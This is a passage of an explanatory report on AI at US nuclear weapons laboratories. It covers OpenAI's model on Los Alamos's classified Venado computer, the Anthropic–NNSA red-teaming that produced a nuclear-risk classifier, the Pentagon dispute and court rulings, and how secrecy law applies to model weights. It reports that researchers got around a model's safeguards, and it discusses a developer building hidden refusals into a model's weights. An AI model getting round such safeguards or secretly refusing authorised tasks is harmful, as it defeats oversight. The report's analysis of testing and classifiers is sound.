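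Whether Venado still counts as a home for frontier AI depends on which model it now runs. If o3 is still the main model, weapons scientists are using one that was about 20 months old by December 2026 and well behind the frontier. OpenAI may have delivered newer models without announcing them. An adversary would learn something about the laboratory's capabilities from the name of the current model, but the laboratory was willing to name o3 in 2025.

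Researchers outside the classified network can get new models more easily. In July OpenAI promised about 2,000 Genesis researchers $4 million of access to Codex, its programming tool, or roughly $2,000 each. It also offered participating researchers up to $10 million of model use for $2.5 million. Two large projects were offered $3 million of free use. One is a search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, and the other is a survey of scientific problems that AI could already solve with existing data. Some laboratory leaders will get early access to new models. Isolation makes every upgrade to the classified system harder, so a physicist doing unclassified research may have a better model than a colleague working on warheads.

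### Uses, demand and dependence

In August 2025, the laboratory said that uses for the models included studying how plutonium ages and making sure that guardrails against biological threats work. Plutonium decays slowly, which damages the metal and leaves helium inside it. The laboratories need to know how long a warhead's plutonium core will last. Teresa Robbins, then acting head of NNSA, listed more general uses for AI across the agency: analysing diagnostic data, improving the design of experiments and running facilities better.

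Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that AI tools working on classified data might help find a high explosive that is less likely to go off when dropped, or one made without toxic chemicals. He said they might also make weapon components cheaper and easier to manufacture. These are hopes and not results, but they go further than OpenAI's January 2025 description of the nuclear work.

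Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating that staff can give a simulated weapon whatever "disease" they want to study, then detonate it in a thousand variations. Venado could run these simulations without OpenAI's models. A language model is a poor substitute for a physics code, but it could help write the code, prepare the runs or sort through the output. It is not publicly known how much of this work o3 does.

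Grider said demand for the model was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he said, though he gave no user numbers. His account is decent evidence that the model saves time, since weapons scientists had other ways to do their work and chose this one. It is much weaker evidence that the answers are right, because people also come to depend on tools that are usually right and occasionally wrong in ways they don't notice.

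Grider, a career programmer, hopes the laboratory can "get out of the code business". But Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of the AI office, pointed out that junior researchers used to learn by doing the routine work that AI now does, so the laboratory has to be deliberate about training their successors. This matters more for weapons than for most fields because Los Alamos can't easily hire people from elsewhere who can tell when a weapons code is wrong.

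### The open research that lost its computer

Venado's move to the classified network cut off a number of research projects, Keating reports. He doesn't name them, but the laboratory's series on Venado's first year describes the kind of work the machine had been doing. Danny Perez's team used it to train models of how atoms interact, including in materials for the walls of fusion reactors. The team ran tens of thousands of quantum calculations a day and could produce a new model within 24 hours. On other machines, the calculations for each model would have taken weeks.

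In a later part of the series, Los Alamos National Laboratory described a second group that trained a model with 3 billion weights to predict how and when materials break. Most earlier scientific models had fewer than a million weights, and researchers had to retrain them for each material. This model covered five materials, including steel, shale and a plastic-bonded explosive. Other researchers used Venado to predict how energy grids behave.

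Some of this work could probably continue. The materials group ran most of its physics simulations on Chicoma, a computer for open science, and found that much smaller models sometimes did well enough. Work with a weapons application could also move with Venado to the classified network, at least for staff with clearances. Projects that needed both a large AI machine and open publication had the most to lose.

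Chadwick said Venado's move to the secure network had always been planned, although in 2024 staff had talked about moving only part of the computer. The science side of the laboratory had helped pay for Venado and seems to have had use of it for little more than a year.

In August 2025 the laboratory expected to install another AI machine for basic research in 2026. Keating reported that two computers, Mission for classified work and Vision for open research, would arrive that summer, but Vision is now due in 2027–28. Open researchers could therefore wait two years or more for a proper replacement. This is a drawback of the OpenAI deployment, though not entirely OpenAI's doing, and it affected the kind of science that Genesis is meant to speed up.

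### A tool or an untested product

Staff at Los Alamos mostly regard AI as a tool. "They think we're building Skynet; that's not what's going on here at all," Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, told Vox, referring to the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Alex Scheinker, who uses AI to run the laboratory's particle accelerator, called it "just more math". Geoff Fairchild of the AI office couldn't remember ever discussing the chance of an AI catastrophe with colleagues.

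Those who reject the Skynet comparison are right. Nothing public suggests that the model on Venado can control a weapon, and an isolated chatbot is very different from a launch system. Keating told Lawfare that over months of reporting he had become less worried about AI seizing nuclear weapons. He now worries more about people using the weapons with AI's help, and about officials who trust a system's output without understanding how the system produced it.

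Laboratories calibrate their tools, but neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has published any test of how often o3 is wrong about plutonium, explosives or simulation code. Their announcements mention joint work on AI safety and on the reasoning of o1, an earlier model. The government's nuclear-risk tests measure whether a model could help an outsider build a bomb, not whether a weapons scientist can rely on it.

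Detailed criticism of the Venado deployment itself is hard to find, although the title of Gizmodo's article, *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game*, showed unease on the first day. The case against the deployment is that the government put a general-purpose product, built for the public, into weapons work without any public evidence that it was reliable there. The laboratory may well have run thorough tests in private, and its scientists can check simulation code against records of real explosions. Mistakes in a summary of old documents or in advice on which experiment to run next would be harder to catch, and outsiders can't tell how carefully anyone looks for them. Los Alamos, Livermore and DOE headquarters did not respond when Scientific American sought comment for its article on AI in the weapons programme.

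*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that bringing AI companies into the weapons laboratories gives spies more to steal and more places to break in. A hacker who wanted only a company's model might enter a system close to nuclear work, and the United States could mistake the theft for an attack on its deterrent. The commentary warns that even isolated networks can be breached, but most of the danger it describes is in the unclassified systems around them, where companies and laboratories exchange data. By that reasoning, o3's weights are probably safer on Venado than almost anywhere else at the laboratory.

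Los Alamos could answer the question about reliability without revealing secrets. It already works with OpenAI to measure how safely scientists can use AI at the laboratory bench. They could test the Venado model on unclassified problems in metallurgy and simulation code, and publish the error rates.

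## Anthropic's nuclear-risk work and its removal from government

Anthropic began working with the weapons complex in April 2024, when it let NNSA staff test whether its model, Claude, could help someone build a nuclear weapon. This was nine months before OpenAI agreed to put its models on Venado. In 2025, Anthropic also offered Claude to the whole staff of Lawrence Livermore. Both arrangements came into doubt in February 2026, when Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products after a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

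### Testing Claude and building the classifier

NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, posing as adversaries and trying to get dangerous answers from it. The work began six months before Biden's October 2024 memorandum called for such tests. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on it that November.

Neither side appears to have published what the testers learned about Claude's knowledge of weapons. But the tests led to a classifier, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. This separate AI system labels conversations with Claude as concerning or harmless.

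Both sides had something to protect. NNSA couldn't give the company classified information about what makes a question dangerous, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. According to Anthropic, they worked around this in four steps:

1. NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of indicators that separate talk of weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic's team to see it.
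2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from examples that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. The company then revised the classifier and repeated the cycle.

This let Anthropic build a filter without learning the secrets behind it. But the company can't easily tell whether NNSA left an important indicator off the list because it was too sensitive to share.

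In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. Since the only errors were missed threats, the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed must equal the 3.8% of all prompts that it mislabeled, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If the test had exactly 300 prompts, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

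Eighty-one prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 44% chance of making no mistakes on 81 of them. Even a low false alarm rate matters because most people who ask a chatbot about nuclear weapons are presumably students or people following the news. If 10 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations were dangerous, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them but, at a 1% false alarm rate, would also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Anthropic also revised the classifier between rounds of testing on similar prompts, which can inflate the final score.

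Early use confirmed some of this. Anthropic tested the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, and it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, then correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic's own red team, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but Anthropic's account gives no error rates for real traffic.

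Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and calls the promise that Claude won't help build a bomb "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. The objection has some force, because without NNSA's findings outsiders can't tell how much danger there was to begin with. But it probably goes too far, because a model could still help a weapons builder by gathering scattered public information, explaining it and correcting mistakes. Testers who know the secrets are the right people to judge how useful that help would be.

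Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA. Such a filter works only when the developer can monitor the model's traffic, so it would not stop someone who ran a copy of the weights privately.

### Claude at Livermore

In July 2025 Anthropic announced that it was extending Claude for Enterprise, its product for large organisations, to all of Livermore. FedScoop reported that the expansion followed a pilot and a March event for thousands of the laboratory's scientists. Anthropic said Claude would be available to about 10,000 scientists, researchers and other staff, and would support research on nuclear deterrence, energy and materials. The number who used it may have been much smaller.

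Anthropic's work with DOE and the military grew at the same time. A week after the Livermore announcement, Anthropic announced an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar deals. When Anthropic announced its Genesis memorandum in December 2025, it cited the classifier and its work with Livermore as past projects.

### The contract dispute

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, describes how these bans led to a crisis. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,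 and gave the company until 27 February to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Part of the argument was about nuclear war. According to a defence official cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile heading for the United States. The two sides gave very different accounts of that discussion, so it is weak evidence for either side's position.

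The government held that a supplier may not limit what the military lawfully does. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", as Liang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued that federal law already restricted the uses that worried Anthropic. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said, according to Buntz (2026) in *Can your lab still use Claude?*. The government's position has a serious democratic argument behind it, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither the public nor Congress chooses Anthropic's executives.

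On weapons, Amodei said that AI was not yet reliable enough to kill without human involvement, and that nobody had settled who would be responsible when it did. "We don't want to sell something that we don't think is reliable," he said. On surveillance, he argued that AI could make it possible on a new scale, for example by analysing private data that the government buys. A use can be lawful simply because legislators never expected it to be possible. The Pentagon offered written acknowledgements of the existing restrictions, but Anthropic rejected them because it thought they contained loopholes.

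The government's argument is strongest against a company that could interfere during an operation, and weaker against limits agreed in advance, since the Pentagon can refuse to sign and buy from someone else. It did that on 27 February, when OpenAI announced its own agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. If his description is accurate, the Pentagon could accept something close to Anthropic's two limits, and the disagreement may have been over whether the company or existing law and policy would define them.

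About an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, although ending the contract would have settled the matter. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Buntz says the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. He made the formal determination on 3 March, and the company received notice by email the next day. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

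### What the order meant for DOE

DOE had no public part in the dispute, but Trump's order covered it too. An NNSA spokesperson said the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, cancelled its deal with Anthropic and removed the company from its main list of suppliers. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* named Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory among the places that had been using Claude.

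It was unclear how quickly the laboratories had to act. Trump's post mentioned a six-month phase-out, which Salem took to cover agencies in general and Buntz took to cover only military users. Livermore had until late August to move its staff to a replacement if Salem was right, and otherwise had to stop at once.

Hegseth caused more confusion by announcing that anyone doing business with the military was barred from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this could have applied to the contractors that run the national laboratories, because the laboratories also do research for the Pentagon. Amodei said the label affected only work connected to military contracts. Buntz reported that organisations unsure of the rules were freezing new uses of Claude, separating accounts by contract and trying other models.

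The nuclear-risk tests may have been the most important thing at stake. DOE does not appear to have published the result of its review, so it is unclear whether NNSA stopped testing Claude or for how long. Anthropic operates the classifier and could keep it running without the government. But each new model may contain more knowledge than the last, and Anthropic can't judge by itself whether the old indicators are still adequate. A long break in testing would therefore make the classifier less trustworthy even if it kept running.

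None of the arguments for removing Claude from military systems applies to testing it for nuclear risk. A tester doesn't rely on the model, and a government that distrusts a supplier has more reason to examine its products, particularly when millions of people can use them. But Trump ordered a stop to "all use of Anthropic's technology", and DOE's review covered every use. The simplest protection would be to exempt safety testing from any future ban and keep testing agreements separate from DOE's purchases. Otherwise, a dispute over military contracts can interrupt testing that helps protect the public from nuclear risk.

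### The two court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company won in San Francisco and lost in Washington.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, suspending the designation while the case continued. Kapoor (2026) reports in *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic* that she delayed the order for seven days so the government could appeal. NCT, a small news site citing Bloomberg, reported that the injunction also blocked Trump's directive to other agencies and that the Justice Department filed its appeal on 2 April. The block on the directive mattered most for DOE because the directive had triggered its review.

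Lin ruled for Anthropic again on 27 August, calling the designation "illegal and baseless" and finding "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, she thought the Pentagon could cite no credible threat and was punishing the company for publicly criticising the government's negotiating position.

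The Washington case concerned a 2018 procurement security law. On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's decision two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Neomi Rao agreed, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

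Katsas's concern is reasonable for a model that its developer keeps updating, but less persuasive for an isolated copy like the one on Venado, which OpenAI can't alter after delivery. A developer could still train a restriction into the weights before delivery, and the customer might not find it until the model refused a task. The same reasoning could apply to almost any AI company, since they all decide how their models behave.

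Anthropic made a similar point on 13 October when it asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said Hegseth had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

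By 20 November, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. There was no public sign of a settlement by early December.

The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but does not require DOE to do anything. A laboratory could therefore use Claude for fusion research and still have to keep it out of a Pentagon-funded project.

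### Whether the laboratories use Claude again

Some federal workers got Claude back quickly. Swift (2026) reported on 6 April, in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*, that users of Claude for Government were receiving notices that they could return. Later that month, the White House was discussing wider civilian use with Anthropic, while the Pentagon kept its ban. An official quoted in RedState's *The Pentagon Blacklisted Anthropic. Federal Agencies Are Using It Anyway* (2026) said there was "progress with the White House" but none with the Pentagon. Agencies that protect energy and financial systems were interested in Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws.

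On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models from everyone. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, but Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations that officials had approved, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The Pentagon's separate supply-chain dispute with Anthropic was also still having effects. In June, parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, lost access to Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026).

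By autumn Anthropic was openly taking part in Genesis again. On 8 October the White House named it among 11 partners that had together promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. DOE would be unlikely to welcome this contribution if it still meant to remove Anthropic from all its work, so scientists at some laboratories have probably regained access to Claude or soon will. But there is no public confirmation that Livermore has restored access or that NNSA is testing Anthropic's models again.

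The courts gave Anthropic some protection from the president's order, but they can't secure its place in the laboratories. Even if a judge blocks an unlawful ban, DOE can still let a subscription expire, choose another supplier for the Platform or leave a company out of the next round of agreements. The sensible response for a laboratory is to avoid making important work depend on one company's model, and to keep prompts, data and test results in a form it can move to another model.

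## How nuclear secrecy law applies to AI models and research

Before a weapons laboratory can move its prompts and test results to another company's model, someone has to decide whether they are classified. For nuclear work, that depends mainly on the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress rewrote in 1954.

### What "born secret" means

The Act, at section 2014(y) of Title 42 of the US Code, defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

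- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Information stops being Restricted Data only when officials declassify it or remove it from the category, according to DOE's *Restricted Data*. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the information, so a physicist at Los Alamos and a student working from library books can both create Restricted Data. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes how the government classified an atomic bomb design that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, produced on paper from public sources in 1976.

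By contrast, ordinary classification under Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, applies only after an authorised official decides that releasing the information would damage national security. The information must also belong to the government, come from work done for it, or be under its control. A president can rewrite the order, but only Congress can change the definition of Restricted Data.

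DOE's regulations soften the doctrine. Under eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is presumed secret until the director of DOE's Office of Classification rules on it. The director considers how widely known the information is, whether it would help another country or a terrorist build a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt, the director can't classify it. When a private person produces the information without a government contract, only the energy secretary or deputy secretary can classify it, and must do so in writing. DOE must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, but the notice can leave out the details.

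That last rule is hard to reconcile with the idea of a secret at birth. The secretary's signature has no effect if the student's design is already Restricted Data, but if the signature is what makes the design secret, then private work starts out unrestricted, like any other information.

The difference matters because disclosure can be a crime. The criminal provision, as printed on govinfo, applies to anyone who holds Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully". Someone who discloses it with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can be imprisoned for up to life. Disclosing it with "reason to believe" that it will be used for either purpose is also an offence. Under a separate offence, government employees and contractors can be fined up to $12,500 for knowingly disclosing it to someone who isn't authorised to receive it.

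### The *Progressive* case

The government's best-known attempt to use the doctrine against a publisher came in 1979, when it sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written the article after interviewing scientists and DOE employees, and he had no access to classified documents. The government argued that public facts can become secret when someone puts them together in a revealing way.

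Judge Robert Warren sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Hans Bethe, a leading Manhattan Project physicist, had sworn that the article described ideas missing from the public literature, and Warren agreed. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, since that takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it might save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from "blind alleys". He also reasoned that a court could later lift a mistaken injunction but could not reverse a nuclear war that followed from a mistaken refusal.

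That last argument would justify too much. Almost any restriction on speech looks reasonable when weighed against even a small chance of annihilation, and people who worry about AI catastrophe could make the same case for censoring a great deal of computer science.

No higher court reviewed Warren's ruling. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Christianson, in *U.S. v. The Progressive*, adds that none of these articles contained the technical detail needed to design a weapon. The ruling was preliminary and came from a single trial judge, so it doesn't bind other courts. Nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would let Congress make a private citizen's ideas secret from the moment that person thinks of them.

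Zhang and Henderson expect that a court could apply Warren's reasoning to an AI model that assembles public facts into a weapon design. They note that Warren largely inferred the publisher's "reason to believe" from how dangerous the information was. AI developers might be in a worse position than the magazine, because several have publicly warned that their models could soon help people build such weapons, and a prosecutor could quote those warnings. If so, the law would reward developers for keeping quiet about the risks they find.

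### Other limits on nuclear and laboratory information

Most AI work at the laboratories involves no Restricted Data, but other rules can still restrict it.

| Rule | What it covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearances | People who need Restricted Data for their jobs | DOE investigates them first; its highest clearance is called Q |
| Unclassified controlled nuclear information | Some sensitive government information on nuclear sites, materials and older weapons | Staff need a job-related reason to see it, but no clearance |
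| Nuclear export rules (10 CFR 810) | Unclassified nuclear technology and help for foreign nuclear programmes | The energy secretary must authorise the transfer, in general or case by case |
| CRADA protection | Results of joint research that would be commercial secrets if the company had supplied them | The laboratory can withhold them for up to five years |
| Freedom of Information Act exemptions | Government records that the public requests | Agencies can refuse to release several kinds of record |

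Clearing a person under the Act means judging that giving them access "will not endanger the common defense and security", according to govinfo.

The export rules are the most likely to apply to civilian AI. A model trained on a company's private reactor designs could contain controlled technology even if it contains no classified information. Sharing that model with a foreign colleague can count as an export, even within the same building. The rules exempt information that is already public and the results of fundamental research, so a laboratory may find it easier to share a published model than an unpublished one.

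Under the Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 1 covers ordinary classified information. Exemption 3 covers information protected by other laws, including Restricted Data and CRADA results. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information. A requester who successfully challenges one exemption may still be refused under another.

### A commercial model on a classified network

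When a company delivers the weights of a general-purpose model to a weapons laboratory, as OpenAI did for the Venado computer at Los Alamos, the weights arrive as an unclassified trade secret. Running them on a classified network doesn't change them, but the laboratory would normally treat the drives that hold them as classified, because they sit alongside secret material. Only people with security clearances can access that copy, so any company engineers who maintain it need clearances too. The company's other staff can keep using identical weights at the office.

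It is unsettled whether the weights contained Restricted Data before they arrived. Federal regulations define classified matter as anything physical or electronic that "contains or reveals" classified information. They also allow officials to classify a large collection of unclassified facts if its selection or completeness adds enough value. A language model is a very large collection of facts, although few of them concern nuclear weapons.

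Zhang and Henderson suggest that what counts as secret should depend on whether the public has access to a model's weights. If a developer publishes the weights and people can extract nuclear secrets from them, the weights themselves might be born secret. If the developer keeps the weights private and filters the model's answers, perhaps only a dangerous answer would be born secret.

This distinction is practical, but it fits DOE's definition badly because a filter limits what a model reveals without changing what it contains. Officials have strong reason to avoid asking whether the weights of a closed model are Restricted Data. If they were, much of the company's technical staff would be holding nuclear secrets without clearances, and the government would have to clear them or take the model away.

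### The same model after training on weapons-test data

Whether further training makes a model's weights classified depends on the data. DOE presumes that the date, place and approximate yield of US nuclear tests are unclassified, so a laboratory could train a model on those facts without creating a secret. It presumes that detailed bomb designs are classified, along with information about how materials behave in a nuclear explosion if that information is mainly useful for weapons. A laboratory would almost certainly handle weights trained on such information as Restricted Data. When existing guidance doesn't cover something, DOE's rules require at least Secret-level protection while the Office of Classification decides, which should take no more than 90 days.

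People with the right clearance who need the model for their work could then use it. The company could send cleared engineers to the laboratory but couldn't take the new weights back to its own data centre. DOE issues permits that give private companies access to some Restricted Data, but the federal regulations in the eCFR exclude weapon-design information from what permit holders can get.

There is no settled way to determine what such weights contain. A trained reviewer can read a report and mark the secret paragraphs, but nobody can do this with billions of numbers. The laboratory could try to make the model repeat its training data, but a failed attempt would prove only that those testers couldn't do it at the time.

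A single AI model could also break the rule that people see only what they need for their jobs. Records of materials, designs and test results may have different groups of authorised readers, and a model trained on all of them could answer a question from one group with another group's secrets. Separate models would prevent this, but they would lose the connections between records that make a shared model attractive.

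Ownership is also unclear, because DOE's sample agreements for Genesis teams cover only unclassified research. If the company owned the original model and the government controlled the secrets, neither could release the new weights without the other's agreement. The government normally declassifies its other historical secrets after 25 years, with exceptions, but Restricted Data never becomes public automatically. The laboratory would therefore have to guard or destroy the drives holding the weights, even long after the model had stopped being useful.

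### A report on a public model

Suppose NNSA staff ask a public chatbot questions about weapon design and grade the replies. Anyone could get the same replies by asking the same questions, but the grades are sensitive because they show which answers would work. DOE forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on suspected secrets in the open literature. An uncleared blogger can therefore write that the chatbot seems able to explain how to build a bomb, but the people best able to judge that claim can't say whether it is true.

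The full report would go to cleared officials, and to cleared staff at the developer if they needed it to fix the model. DOE would have to review any version meant for the public. Its rules allow it to publish more than it has so far. They direct officials to put secrets in a separate classified addendum when it is important to give the public as much information as possible, and they ban classification that hides errors or prevents embarrassment. A public version could name the model, describe the kinds of question, and give the number of testers.

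It is less certain whether NNSA could publish the overall result. Would-be bomb-makers could learn from a failing grade which model to ask. If NNSA published only passes, readers would soon assume that any model without a published result had failed. For a closed model, NNSA could wait to publish until the developer had fixed the problem. That doesn't work for a model whose weights are already public, since nobody can recall the copies.

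The law is less clear if university researchers without clearances write the report from public sources. The energy secretary could classify it. If they published anyway, a court would face the question that the *Progressive* case left open, and the defendants might be safety researchers. The government has mostly avoided such disputes through agreements. Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in August 2024 to let the federal AI Safety Institute test models for national security risks before release.

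Informal contact of this kind may suit a few large companies, but Zhang and Henderson argue that smaller developers need published thresholds and a clear way to get a model checked. They are right, particularly about developers who plan to release their weights, because these developers can't know what NNSA considers secret and it is too late to ask once the weights are out.

### Which Genesis models can be open

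Gil has said that some Genesis models will be open and others classified. The executive order, as published in the Federal Register, requires the Platform to follow "applicable classification" rules and doesn't create a new kind of secret, so existing law determines much of the division between open and classified models.

DOE's presumptions give a rough idea of what will be classified. Basic science, most civilian reactor technology and magnetic fusion, which holds hot fuel in place with magnetic fields, are presumed unclassified. Enrichment technology is an exception, and the presumption doesn't cover laser fusion, which Livermore studies partly for its weapons work. The ordinary properties of plutonium at room temperature and pressure are generally open, but many of its properties inside an exploding weapon are secret.

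Secrecy law could therefore cause problems for materials models. Scientists want one model that works across a wide range of temperatures and pressures, but a model trained on the full range might have to be kept entirely secret, because nobody can redact part of its weights. A laboratory could train an open model on ordinary conditions and a classified version on the full range. When outside scientists found mistakes in the open model, the laboratory could correct them in the classified one too.

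AI agents make the division between open and classified work harder to maintain. An agent on an open computer might combine thousands of harmless results from different laboratories into one that DOE would classify. DOE's rules rely on a person to notice that material might be classified and submit it for review, but an agent might save the combined result to a shared drive before anyone reads it. A filter on agents' output, similar to the classifier that Anthropic built with NNSA, might catch some of these cases.

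### Whether the law reaches general AI research

The Act covers only nuclear matters. If a Los Alamos scientist develops a better way to train language models, the method isn't Restricted Data unless its description reveals information about weapons or nuclear materials. This holds even if the scientist developed it on a classified computer, although reviewers would have to clear the paper before its release. DOE presumes that mathematics and engineering are unclassified.

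The government would need other powers to keep general AI research secret. Ordinary classification can cover research that the government does, pays for or controls, but not what a company discovers with its own money. A 1951 law lets officials block a patent application and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, but a company can avoid the patent office by treating its discovery as a trade secret. Export controls can keep a model from foreigners, but they are poorly suited to stopping Americans from publishing ideas. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used them to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models.

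In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations examined government powers over secret patents, public research on cryptography and Restricted Data in a single report.

Congress could write a law that made some AI research "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it is created. Such a law would affect far more people than the nuclear one, because hardly anyone outside the weapons programme needs to design a warhead, while companies and universities around the world work on training methods. The same method may also be used by a hospital and in a cyberattack. A workable definition would have to be much narrower than "all data concerning" AI.

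Federal law may limit how far states can regulate nuclear information in AI models. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass deaths with nuclear and other weapons. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act might have overridden the nuclear part anyway, because Congress may have left nuclear information entirely to the federal government.

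### The pause in cryptography research

In late 2026 the government sought secrecy for AI research unrelated to nuclear weapons. Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately helped find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies told the government. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, then asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered cryptography research, and all three did, according to two people cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, is less sure that every company stopped.

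Anthropic and OpenAI responded in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from developing new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

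Geo News reports that the NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a first look at significant code-breaking results. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. That uncertainty reflects the lack of a legal equivalent of Restricted Data for codes. Without one, officials couldn't simply treat the findings as secret from birth, as they could with a bomb design.

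Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the work instead. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. Some foreign cryptographers at US companies might lose access to their own results. Sam Altman of OpenAI sided with the government, saying on a podcast that officials were right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

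A short delay can be useful when defenders know how to use it, even though Soghoian is probably right that the findings won't stay exclusive for long. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to safer cryptography by the middle of 2027, and other organisations need time to do the same. Warren made a similar point about the hydrogen bomb, that a secret can be worth keeping even if others will eventually discover it.

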